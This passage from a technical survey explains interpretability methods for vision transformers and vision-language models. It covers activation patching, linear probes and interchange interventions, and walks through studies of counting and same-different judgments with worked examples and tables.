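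Removing a direction and adding it can give different results. In Chameleon-7B, removing the text–image direction lowered performance, but adding the direction did not reliably restore it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the useful signal lies in how the component along this direction varies from token to token. Adding the same amount to every token does not restore that variation.

### Activation patching

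Activation patching does not require a direction. It replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another image:

$$h^{\ell}_{i}(\text{target}) \;\leftarrow\; h^{\ell}_{i}(\text{source})$$

where i is the token and ℓ the layer. The researcher runs the source image and stores its activations, then runs the target image up to layer ℓ, makes the replacement and lets the remaining layers finish. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of images determines what the experiment can find, because patching detects only activations that deal with the difference between the two.

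Suppose the source shows two red circles, and the target shows the same red circle on the left but a blue triangle on the right. The following logits (the scores from which the model picks its answer) are invented:

| Run | "Same" | "Different" | Difference m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Target image | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| Target, with the left circle's tokens replaced | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
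| Target, with as many background tokens replaced | 0.6 | 2.5 | −1.9 |

A recovery score, in the form that *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses, expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the two images:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}} = \frac{1.0 - (-2.0)}{4.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.5$$

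A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means the output moved all the way to the source's. A negative score means the output moved away from the source's. Scores can also exceed 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes of a similar measure. The background patch scores 0.02.

In this example the answer flips to "same" once R exceeds 0.33, so a researcher who counted only flips would miss a patch that scored 0.25. The choice between logits and probabilities can also affect the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the language model GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts, and found that measuring probability made the last token of a sentence's subject look more important than measuring the logit difference did.

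The left circle is identical in the two images, so its tokens can differ between the runs only because attention has brought in information about the object on the right. If replacing them changes the answer, they contain information about the object on the right and the answer depends on it. But the experiment doesn't show whether this information is that object's colour and shape or the finished judgment "same". A useful control would be a source image in which the object on the right is a green square. The correct answer is still "different", so this patch should not produce "same".

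Patching in the opposite direction, from the "different" image into the "same" image, tests something else. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring an answer shows that the patched activations are sufficient for it in that setting, whereas breaking an answer shows that they are necessary. If the answer requires two components together, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but breaking either one disrupts it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but breaking only one has no effect.

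Lepori and colleagues flipped "same" judgments with an interchange intervention, which exchanges only part of a token's representation, whereas ordinary patching exchanges all of it.

### Probes that point in the wrong direction

An intervention on a probe's direction can fail even though the model uses the property. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the way researchers fit probes for numerical properties. If one describes the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, the fitted probe gives component i the weight

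$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_i}{\sigma_i^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where covᵢ is the covariance of the component with the property, σᵢ² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, λ is zero, so a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight on the basis of a tiny covariance. The probe then points mostly along directions in which the activations barely differ from one input to the next. Exchanging that part of the vector between two inputs changes almost nothing.

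Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model that earlier work had shown to use a linear representation of people's birth years. They replaced the component of one person's vector along a probe's direction with the same component of another person's vector, then measured the squared error between the predicted decade of birth and the second person's. With the unpenalized probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Choosing a penalty for its effect on the output reduced the error to 7.1, and training a direction on the interventions themselves reduced it to 6.4. A researcher who had only the unpenalized probe would have wrongly concluded that the model does not use birth years.

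A test on new data would have exposed that probe, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. This check is not always enough. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unpenalized probe was about ten times more accurate on new data than the penalized one, and interventions along its direction still did practically nothing. (The theory covers probes for numerical properties. Emneby and colleagues leave classifiers, which most studies use, to later work.)

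Zhang and colleagues had to reverse a conclusion for a related reason. They first estimated the text–image direction in Chameleon-30B without passing real images through the model, and removing it had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they re-estimated the direction from real images, removing it in the middle layers lowered performance by 33.2 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task.

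A probe that points in a useful direction may still put much of its weight on features the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's activations into thousands of features. They compared the features that a truth probe weighted most with those that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", and only about 12% were the same. Removing shared features flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements that weren't used to rank the features, the gap was smaller. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, so the probe-only features also had a considerable effect.

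### A ViT that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used probes and patching on the same ViT. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, which has twelve layers and patches 32 pixels wide, to count the objects in an image, from 1 to 10. The objects were black squares that filled one patch and black rectangles that filled three in a row, so every patch was either completely black or empty. Each count had 100 images, a quarter of them held back for testing, and the model reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

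The main patching experiments used two images, one showing a square A and a rectangle B, and the other showing only A. The model correctly answered 2 for the first image and 1 for the second. Huang and Chang replaced activations one layer at a time and measured the difference between the logits for 2 and 1.

| Tokens replaced | Source image | Target image | Change in the answer | Where it works |
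|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those at B's position | A and B | A only | 1 → 2 | Early layers |
| Those at B's position | A only | A and B | 2 → 1 | Early layers |
| Those of object A | A and B | A only | 1 → 2 | Middle layers |
| Those of object A | A only | A and B | 2 → 1 | Middle layers |
| CLS | A and B | A only | 1 → 2 | Last layers |
| CLS | A only | A and B | 2 → 1 | Last layers |

The early-layer results are expected, since replacing B's tokens with empty ones at that stage is much like erasing B from the picture. The results for object A are more surprising because A is present in both images, so the patch neither adds nor removes an object, yet the answer changes to that of the source. A's token must have received information about B, as the left circle's did in the invented example.

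Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to predict the count from one object token, one background token or the CLS token of each image. All the probes did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, the score for object tokens rose but stayed low, while the score for the CLS token rose above 90%. In the last layers, the score for object tokens also passed 90%, and the probes could predict the count from background tokens too.

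The probes and interventions therefore give conflicting results in three places. Replacing object tokens in the middle layers changes the answer, although a probe recovers little of the count from them. In the last layers, a probe can recover the count from object tokens, but replacing them has no effect. A probe can also recover the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, several layers before replacing that token changes the answer.

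Huang and Chang suggest an account that they call preliminary. In the early layers, the answer depends on what each patch shows. In the middle layers, attention collects information from the object tokens and writes it into the CLS token, so what the CLS token already contains has little influence on the answer. By the last layers this transfer is over, and the answer depends only on the CLS token, although the patch tokens still contain the count.

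*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023), an earlier study of ViT-B/32 as an image classifier, fits this account. The researchers applied the model's own classifier to its patch tokens and found that 60.73% of them ranked the correct category first in the last layer. That share fell to 0.12% when they stopped patch tokens from attending to one another, but did not change when they stopped patch tokens from attending to the CLS token. If patch tokens take little from the CLS token, altering the CLS token in a middle layer can affect the answer only through whatever part of the change remains in that token at the last layer. The researchers also found that linear probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered for the classification.

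### How far the counting results go

Part of the contrast in the last layers follows from the architecture. A standard ViT classifies from the CLS token, so after the twelfth layer, replacing patch tokens cannot change the answer and replacing the CLS token must change it. The informative results come from slightly earlier layers, where attention could still have carried a patch's content into the CLS token. One experiment in the appendix used an image with a rectangle and three squares and a second image with only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's tokens from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 in the seventh to ninth layers, but no longer did so in the tenth, although two layers remained.

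In that example, the answer never reached 4, even when Huang and Chang patched the rectangle together with two of the squares. When they patched the rectangle and one square, it reached 3, but only in the seventh and eighth layers. They take this as a sign that the count in middle-layer object tokens is inaccurate, which agrees with the probe results.

A different explanation is that these tokens don't contain a count. In the two-object experiment, A's token might contain something like "there is another object to the lower right", which later layers use when they add up the objects. Changing that information would be enough to change the answer, but a probe trained on images with objects in random places would find little in it that predicts the total. The two images also differ in how much of the picture is black, and A's token might contain information about that instead. Patching shows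 that the token affects the answer, but it replaces everything in the token, not only the information the probe was trained to find.

The low probe scores may also be partly due to a lack of data. If the probes used the same images as the model, they had 750 training examples for tokens with 768 entries. The same kind of probe scored above 90% in later layers, so that many examples are enough when the count is strongly encoded, but they may be too few when it is weakly encoded.

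All the results come from a single trained copy of one model, tested on synthetic images whose objects line up perfectly with the image patches. Huang and Chang patched 20 pairs of images and report the same general pattern in all of them.

Similar results for the CLS token have since appeared for photographs. *Lab Note*, a blog post from January 2026, examined five pretrained ViTs on ImageNet. Linear probes could read more about an image's category from the CLS token in deeper layers. *Lab Note* then shuffled the CLS tokens among the images of a batch at one layer, so that each image continued with another image's token. Accuracy fell only when the tokens were shuffled in the last layers. For one of the five, a CLIP model, it barely fell at any layer, because the classifier took the average of the patch tokens as its input rather than the CLS token.

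### When "unused" is the wrong verdict

The post concludes that the network never uses the early information in its CLS tokens. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the network can classify about as accurately without it. These claims differ when a model holds the same information in more than one place, because the model may use one copy and still classify well without it.

In the counting model's last layers, a probe can read the count as accurately from background tokens as from object tokens. Replacing A's token leaves the others in place, and the CLS token could still be reading the count from them. Replacing every patch token at once would settle the question for the layers before the last, but Huang and Chang report no such experiment. Some networks also compensate for disabled components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which take over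 when researchers disable the head that normally does a job, and cite an estimate that backup heads restore about 70% of its effect. The same information can also be encoded along several directions. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers remove a probe's direction, fit a new probe to what is left and repeat this until no linear probe succeeds, then measure the effect on the output.

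Information may also lose its influence because of what later layers write. The contents of the CLS token in layer 6 remain in its residual stream in layer 12 unless another layer cancels them. But later additions may be much larger, or the early information may lie along a direction that the classifier ignores. The blog post has some evidence for the second possibility. In its standard ViT, a probe trained on an early layer classified that layer's tokens much better than the model's final classifier did, so how the CLS token represents the category seems to change with depth. In such a case, the property may be unused in one token at one layer even though the model as a whole depends heavily on it.

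A model may use some information only on certain inputs. A same-different model, for example, might compare shapes first, and colours only if the shapes match. Removing colour information would change none of its answers on pairs with different shapes, but colour would determine its answer on two circles. A test set with few matching shapes would therefore make colour look unused. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kind of inputs researchers tested.

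Finally, an intervention can put the model into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then combining the first coordinate of one natural activation, (1, 0), with the second coordinate of another, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention on real networks also produced activations unlike the natural ones.

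If the unnatural part of the change lies in directions that the later layers don't use, it doesn't affect the output. But it can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, and the output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common this is in practice.

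Every successful patch of A's token in the counting study creates a mixed state of this kind, in which one token carries traces of a second object while all the others come from an image with only one object. A helpful control would be to patch A's token between two images with equal counts but the other objects in different places. If the answer stayed the same, mixing tokens from two images would not by itself disturb the count.

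### The four possible outcomes

Whether a probe can read a property from a token and whether the answer depends on that token are separate questions, and the counting study has examples of all four combinations:

| | Replacing the token changes the answer | Replacing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Count decodable** | CLS token in the last layers | CLS token in the middle layers; object tokens in the last layers |
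| **Count not decodable, or only weakly** | Object tokens in the early and middle layers | CLS token in the early layers |

When a probe can read a property from a token but replacing the token has no effect, researchers still have to rule out that the same information is available elsewhere in the model before calling it unused. If the experiment changed the token only along the probe's direction, the model may also be using a different direction for that property.

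A linear probe can fail to read the property from a token that matters, for either of two reasons. The token may represent the property in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, in which case a nonlinear probe should find it. Or the token may contain only part of the information needed to compute the property. For example, B's tokens matter to the count in the first layers because they show that there is an object at that position, but no probe could read the total from them before attention has brought in information about the other objects.

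The CLS token starts out the same for every image, so it is unsurprising that a probe can read little about the count from it in the early layers and that replacing it there has no effect. A pair of negative results like this is generally the hardest outcome to establish, because a better probe or a different set of images could overturn either one.

A token may affect the model's answer through something other than the property a probe decodes from it. The CLS token in the last layers contains the count, but replacing the token also replaces everything else it encodes. A better test is to change only the part that encodes the count, for instance from 2 to 3, and check whether the model then answers 3.

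## Same-different judgments traced through a vision transformer

In 2024 Lepori and colleagues ran this kind of targeted test on same-different judgments. They changed only the part of an object's tokens that encodes one property, such as its colour, and checked whether the ViT gave the correct answer for the new colour. They also analysed attention and trained linear probes on the same models. They concluded that several pretrained ViTs, once fine-tuned on the task, make the judgment in two stages. Early layers mostly process each object separately (the perceptual stage), and later layers compare the objects (the relational stage).

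### Stimuli and models

The 16 shapes and 16 colours give 256 objects, and each image for the same-different task shows two of them on a white background. The training set has 6,400 images, half of them "same", and the test set has another 6,400. The colour of each pixel varies randomly around the object's colour, with new values in every image. Two red circles never match pixel for pixel, so a model can't solve the task by comparing one pixel from each object.

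The objects are about 28 pixels wide and line up with the patch grid. Each object lies inside a block of four patches in ViT-B/16, with a little room to shift at random, and inside a single patch in ViT-B/32. The researchers therefore always know which tokens belong to which object, and no token covers parts of two objects.

The RMTS images contain two pairs, one of which is always in the top left corner. Most of the experiments use a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16, fine-tuned separately on each task. It was right on 99.3% of the same-different test images and 98.3% of the RMTS ones.

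### From attention within objects to attention between them

To describe what a head does, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of an object's attention leaves the object. For each of the two objects in an image, let s be the share of its tokens' attention that goes to patches outside that object, leaving out the CLS token. The head's score is the larger of the two shares, averaged over 1,000 images:

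$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{n=1}^{1000} \max\left(s_{n,1},\, s_{n,2}\right)$$

A head with a score near 0 is local, because each object's tokens read almost only from that object, and one with a score near 1 is global.

In the CLIP model, most heads in the first half of the network are local, and global heads dominate the deeper layers. Lepori and colleagues also plotted the strongest head of each kind in every layer, numbering the twelve layers from 0 to 11. Attention within an object peaks at layer 3. Attention from one object to the other in its pair peaks at layer 6 in the same-different task and at layer 5 in RMTS. In RMTS, attention from one pair to the other peaks later still. One would expect this order, since the model has to judge each pair before comparing the two judgments. In ViT-B/32, attention within and between objects peaks at the same layers as in the CLIP model.

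A head can score high without comparing objects. An object covers 4 of the 196 patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the image would score 0.98 and count as global. The peak in attention between objects is better evidence of a comparison, because the other object also covers only 2% of the image and would get little attention by chance. A low score can also mislead, since a head in which every token attends only to itself would score 0 even though it combines nothing within the object.

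The researchers looked at a few attention heads on one image to see what local attention might be doing. A head in layer 1 connected each object's tokens from left to right. A head in layer 5 connected all four tokens of an object with one another, and a head in layer 6 connected the tokens of one object with those of the other.

### Late attention to the background

From about layer 4, object tokens attend more and more to background patches. After layer 6, nearly all of their attention goes there. The late layers may still use information about the objects despite this attention pattern.

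An object token keeps its own content in the residual stream whether or not it attends to the object again. The measurement also covers only what the object tokens read, and the CLS token or the background tokens could be collecting information from the objects at the same time. Some background patches may have become register tokens that hold information about both objects. Lepori and colleagues favour this explanation and report that their models often move object information into a set of background tokens.

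However, the amount of attention that late layers give to background patches is weak evidence that those patches act as registers. In a same-different image, 188 of the 196 patches are background, so even attention would send 96% of the weight there. Evidence for registers would have to show that the attention concentrates on a few background patches and that changing those patches changes the answer. The published interventions all act on object tokens, so they don't test the second point.

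### Swapping colour without changing shape

An interchange intervention copies one property from a source image into a base image. Suppose the base image shows a red circle and a blue circle, so the correct answer is "different". The source image also contains a red object. The researcher runs the model on both images, then replaces the part of the blue circle's tokens that encodes colour with the same part of the red source object's tokens. If this changes only the colour, the model should now answer "same". The correct answer for the source image is also "different", so the intervention can't succeed by copying that answer.

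The difficulty is to find the part that encodes colour, which may be spread over all 768 entries of a token. Lepori and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which learns where to cut. At one layer, it multiplies the base token and the source token by a rotation matrix R. This expresses both vectors in new coordinates without losing any information. A mask m, made of zeros and ones, then selects the coordinates to exchange, and the method rotates the result back:

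$$h' = R^{\top}\left[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\right]$$

A two-entry example shows why the rotation matters. Suppose colour lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and everything else along (−0.8, 0.6). In these new coordinates, the base token (2, 1) becomes (2, −1) and the source token (5, 0) becomes (3, −4). Replacing only the base token's first new coordinate with the source's gives (3, −1), which is (2.6, 1.8) in the original entries. Both original entries have changed, although the token's component along the second direction stays the same. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a task with the same structure as RMTS and argues that finding an algorithm's variables in a trained network requires some translation of this sort.

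The ViT stays frozen. Training adjusts R and m until the intervened model gives the answer that the swap should produce, with a penalty for swapping many coordinates. The mask starts with values between 0 and 1 and gradually becomes binary. Lepori and colleagues ran a separate search for each property and layer, using 2,000 pairs of base and source images, and tested the result on test-set images.

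In ViT-B/16, the researchers made the search harder by shuffling the source object's four tokens during training. The upper right token of the base object might then receive its new shape from the lower left token of the source. One patch shows only about a quarter of a shape, so the intervention can work only if each token contains information about the whole object. Attention between the object's tokens is the obvious way for each token to get that information.

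In the early layers of CLIP, the researchers could swap either colour or shape without disturbing the other. They call such a representation disentangled. It appeared in both tasks, and DINOv2 gave similar results. The other models showed it less strongly.

Turning "different" into "same" is the stricter half of the test because the new colour must match and the shape must stay intact, whereas almost any damage to one object could turn "same" into "different". As a control, the researchers copied the property from the wrong object in the source image, which should not produce the intended answer. These swaps flipped the model's answers no more often than chance.

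From layer 5 onwards, the swaps did no better than chance. In the same-different task this is slightly earlier than the peak in attention between the objects, so the model has probably begun to compare the colours, or copied them to other tokens, before the peak. (In RMTS, success stays at about 50% in deep layers. About half of the RMTS source images have the opposite answer to the base image, so Lepori and colleagues suggest that copying the finished answer may be what works there.)

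### Whether the search is too powerful

The main objection to DAS is that it searches for an edit that works, so it may find one even if the model doesn't represent the property that way. A rotation of 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, far more than the 2,000 pairs used to train it. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that exchanging a subspace can create an illusion, because the edit may change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this in 2024.

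Lepori and colleagues reply in a footnote that the problem arises when researchers misuse the method, and that they followed recommended practice by intervening on the residual stream. The objection is serious and the footnote is brief, but their other results provide more support. Success on test images shows that the search did not just memorize its training pairs, and the wrong-object control shows that the content of the source matters. The search also worked less well on DINO and MAE, so its flexibility alone does not guarantee success. These results do not completely rule out a dormant pathway, because an edit could copy the source's real colour into a direction that affects the answer but the model does not normally use for colour.

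### Colours and shapes that no image contains

If the model had memorized which of the 256 objects match, its comparison should fail on an object it was not trained on. Lepori and colleagues tested this by writing new vectors into the colour or shape subspace of both objects. For instance, they gave two objects that differed only in colour the same invented colour vector to change the model's answer from "different" to "same", and they gave two matching objects different invented vectors to produce the opposite change.

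Of the four ways of making the vectors, adding the vectors of two real objects worked best, followed by averaging them. Drawing each entry at random from the range that real objects cover had limited success, and drawing entries from a standard normal distribution had none. All the interventions worked best at layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage.

Lepori and colleagues describe the comparison as "somewhat abstract", which seems right. It works on mixtures of familiar colours and shapes but fails on random vectors, whereas an ideal test for equality would work on any two vectors. It may fail because the researchers wrote the same random vector into all four tokens of an object, while sums and averages kept a separate vector for each position. But the results were broadly similar in ViT-B/32, where each object has only one token, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

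### A direction that means "same"

RMTS lets researchers look for a same-different judgment as an intermediate result. At each layer, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe on the tokens of a pair to predict whether its two objects matched. A linear probe can't compare two objects itself, so high accuracy suggests that the model has already compared them. In the CLIP model, the probe's accuracy reached its ceiling at about layer 5 and stayed there in later layers.

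The probe has one weight vector for "same" and one for "different". The researchers added the "different" vector to the tokens of a matching pair, or the "same" vector to those of a mismatched pair, and let the model finish. The final answer should then change in a way that depends on the pair they left alone:

| Edited pair | Other pair | Answer before | Expected answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
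| Same → different | Same | "Same" | "Different" |
| Same → different | Different | "Different" | "Same" |
| Different → same | Same | "Different" | "Same" |
| Different → same | Different | "Same" | "Different" |

At layer 5, the edit reliably flipped the model's answer. If the "different" vector merely pushed the final answer towards "different", the edit would have failed whenever the other pair was mismatched. The same two vectors worked for pairs of any shape and colour, so the model appears to represent sameness at this layer independently of what the objects look like.

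As a control, the researchers added the vector that agreed with the pair's existing relation, such as the "same" vector to a pair that already matched. This had little effect at any layer, so whether the answer flips depends on the direction of the added vector. A random vector of equal length would be a useful further control.

After layer 5, the probe still reads the relation almost perfectly, but adding its vector no longer reliably flips the answer. The CLS token in the middle layers of the counting model showed the same pattern. Attention between the two objects of a pair also peaks at layer 5 in this task. A natural explanation is that the next layers copy the judgment to wherever the model compares the pairs. The original would then remain in the residual stream, where a probe can still read it but changing it no longer reliably affects the answer.

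The later layers must still use the relation in some form, since the final answer depends on it. Another possibility is that the edit is too weak in late layers, because the researchers added the probe's weights without rescaling them, and a token's vector can grow as layers add to it. Halving or doubling the edit's strength in the DINO and supervised models did not help much.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, reports a similar gap in vision-language models that match exact copies of a shape across two images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the vector from which the model produces its answer chose the right copy in 64% of trials, while the model did so in 41%. Removing the three-dimensional part of the vector that the probe relied on, or making it two to four times as large, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, no more than doing the same to random subspaces. In the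 CLIP model, by contrast, the relation had a clear effect at one layer. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had intervened only at later layers, where the probe still did well.

### High accuracy without two stages

Some ViTs that can do the task do not fit the two-stage account. The table gives test accuracy for each kind of pretraining. The photorealistic images show pairs of rotated 3D objects on a table, and the models were not trained further on them.

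| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Same-different | RMTS | Photorealistic same-different | Two stages in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% | Yes |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% | Yes, less cleanly |
| Supervised ImageNet | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% | Loosely |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% | No |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% | No |
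| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% | No |

MAE mixes local and global attention throughout the network, and adding the probe's vectors is much less effective in this model. MAE still beats the supervised model on both tasks, so a ViT can learn to compare these objects without the sequence found in CLIP, though how it does so is unknown.

The two-stage sequence isn't sufficient for correct answers either. DINOv2's attention also goes through both stages on the photorealistic images, but its answers there are at chance. CLIP is right 93.9% of the time on these images, and its attention peaks at the same layers as before. This is the best evidence that the CLIP result does not depend on flat objects lined up with the patches. But the evidence covers only the attention pattern, because Lepori and colleagues did not repeat the swaps or the RMTS intervention on these images.

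They suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the training objective, since the two models with the cleanest stages had seen by far the most images. Raghu and colleagues had also found that ViTs need a lot of data to learn local attention in their early layers. But the models differ in objective as well as data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of data. Even DINOv2 and DINO differ in more than the amount of data, because DINOv2 also trains on individual patches.

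Lepori and colleagues also report that models with more disentangled shape and colour generalize better. They fine-tuned each model on only 32 of the 256 objects, so that each shape appeared in just two colours, and then tested it on new combinations and on new shapes and colours. They measured disentanglement by the average success of the colour and shape swaps. The correlation is partly built in, because a swap counts as successful only if the model then answers correctly, so a model that often misjudges ordinary images will also score low on disentanglement.

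### Training the two stages into a network

The ViT without pretraining allows a more direct test, because researchers can try to supply what it lacks. Lepori and colleagues added two terms to its training loss, one for the form of the object representations and one for the order of attention.

The disentanglement loss is applied to the tokens at layer 3. One probe learns to predict an object's shape from half of each token's entries, and another learns to predict its colour from the other half. Training adjusts both the probes and the ViT's weights to reduce the probes' errors, which pushes the network to store the two properties separately.

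To apply the pipeline loss, the researchers randomly picked four, six or eight heads in each of several layers before training. The loss rewarded these heads for attending within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between the objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. In RMTS, it also rewarded attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9. It did not specify which tokens should attend to which within these limits.

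| Task | Added loss | Training images | Test images | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Same-different | Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Same-different | Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| RMTS | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| RMTS | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

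(The models apparently trained on 32 shape-colour combinations, since the scores without an added loss match those from the 32-combination experiments.)

Either loss alone raises test accuracy on the same-different task from 76.5% to about 94%. On RMTS, the model stays at or near chance with only one loss and reaches 94.1% with both. Its accuracy drops to 77.4% on new combinations, so it has not learned a fully general rule. The appendix lists 91.4% instead of 94.1% for training with both losses, which may reflect variation between training runs.

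The appendix also breaks the pipeline loss into its parts, and the results qualify the claim that RMTS requires every stage. Accuracy was 91.4% with the disentanglement loss and all three attention terms. It was 87.7% without the reward for attention within objects, 83.2% without the reward for attention between pairs, and 49.9% without the reward for attention between the two objects of a pair. So the model needed separate codes for shape and colour and some pressure to compare the objects in each pair. Rewarding attention within objects may add little because the disentanglement loss already encourages it. A token that shows a quarter of a shape has to get information from the rest of the object before a probe can read the whole shape from it.

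Lepori and colleagues take these results as evidence that a model can fail either by representing the objects badly or by not comparing them properly. The disentanglement loss uses shape and colour labels, and the pipeline loss uses the exact location of every object. Ordinary training supplies neither, so some of the improvement may come simply from this extra information. The experiment therefore shows that a ViT trained from scratch can learn the tasks with such guidance, but it doesn't show that CLIP succeeds for the same reason.

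### Stages and heads in later work

Lepori and colleagues studied models they had fine-tuned on the task, so their results don't show that a ViT compares objects this way when it classifies a photograph or supplies a language model with visual input. They also left it to future work to identify which heads and MLPs carry out each stage. Later studies have partly addressed these gaps, mostly in other models.

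Tartaglini and Lepori found continuity heads in pretrained ViTs, mostly in the first four layers, which is consistent with an early stage that assembles objects from patches. It is still unclear how much these heads contribute in natural images, where other cues also indicate which patches belong to the same object.

*Objects as Addresses* reports that in DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, the heads that best distinguish two objects of one category are in the last layers. This is harder to reconcile with a strict division between early and late layers. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, these heads distinguish even identical copies, which the late-layer probe of Li and colleagues did not. These models were not fine-tuned on a comparison task, so the result does not contradict the finding about CLIP, but it shows that object-by-object processing can continue after global attention begins.

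The shared attention addresses in the same work also show a weakness in the local-to-global score. If all the patches of an object attend to the same region outside it, the score would count the head as global, even though the head groups those patches together.

Minegishi and colleagues studied the language-model part of several vision-language models and found an order that resembles the two stages. In their version of RMTS, the model chooses between two candidate images, one with the samples' pattern and one with the samples' objects. At each layer, they took one vector for each of the two samples and two candidates and measured how similar the vectors were to one another. In the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, the samples were closer to the candidate with the same objects in early layers and closer to the candidate with the same pattern in later layers. The change came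 about 45% of the way through the smaller network and about 30% through the larger one. The 0.8-billion-parameter version, which chose between the candidates at chance, did not show this change.

Minegishi and colleagues found that setting the output of three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B to zero reduced choices of the same-pattern candidate from 100% to 50%. They interpret this as the loss of a relational circuit that normally competes with a circuit for matching objects. But if the object circuit had then determined the choices, the figure should have fallen well below 50%. Each trial appeared twice, with the candidates in both orders, so a model that always gave the same letter would score exactly 50%. The three heads may therefore partly serve to pass on the letter of the chosen image. They seem to do more than that, since disabling them also lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles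 with coloured grids as answers, by more than disabling random heads did. When asked to reason in writing first, the model chose the same-pattern candidate in 100% of trials even without the three heads.

Zhang's work on matching across two images comes closer to identifying the heads that make a comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B encodes each image separately, so its vision encoder can't compare them, and any direct comparison requires tokens of the second image to attend to tokens of the first. Zhang found 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B through which this happens. He then redistributed these heads' attention over the first image while keeping its total constant. Accuracy on matching exact copies, or the same physical point in two photographs, fell by 15 to 32 percentage points. Doing the same to random heads, or to heads with similar amounts of attention, lowered accuracy by at most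 7 points. Because the total stayed constant, the larger drop shows that the comparison depends on where in the first image these heads attend, and not merely on how much.

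## Why vision-language models get comparisons wrong

In a vision-language model, the ViT processes the image and a language model uses its output to produce the answer. If the model picks the wrong box when asked which of two is larger, the ViT may have failed to encode their sizes, or the language model may have received both sizes and failed to use them. A better ViT would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

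### From the image to the answer

The vision encoder, usually a ViT, turns the image into patch tokens. A projector, typically a small network, maps these tokens to vectors of the length the language model uses. The language model then processes the image tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, and produces its answer from the vector at the last position, called the answer position.

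Most of these models place the image before the question, and each token in the language model can attend only to earlier tokens. The image tokens therefore contain no information about the question. The model can compare the two boxes at the image tokens only if it does so for every image, whatever the question. Otherwise it has to compare them at later positions, which can attend to both boxes.

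| Where the comparison fails | What probes show | What a further test shows |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder lacks the information | They fail on the encoder's output | Training only the language model does not help |
| The information is lost on the way | They succeed on the image tokens but fail at the answer position | Training only the language model helps |
| The information arrives but has no effect | They succeed at the answer position, although the model answers wrongly | Changing what the probe reads does not change the answer |

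A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, so another useful test is to freeze the encoder and train only the language model. If accuracy on new images then rises, the encoder's output must already have contained enough information. If it doesn't, the training may be at fault.

### When the smaller object looks larger

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested size comparison with SpatialUncertain, a set of questions about computer-generated rooms. Each size question is about two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs or two paintings. Only the camera moves between the two views. In the reference view, it is about equally far from both objects. In the other view, it is closer to one of them, which then takes up more of the picture.

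For an object that faces the camera, the length in pixels is

$$\ell = f\,\frac{S}{Z}$$

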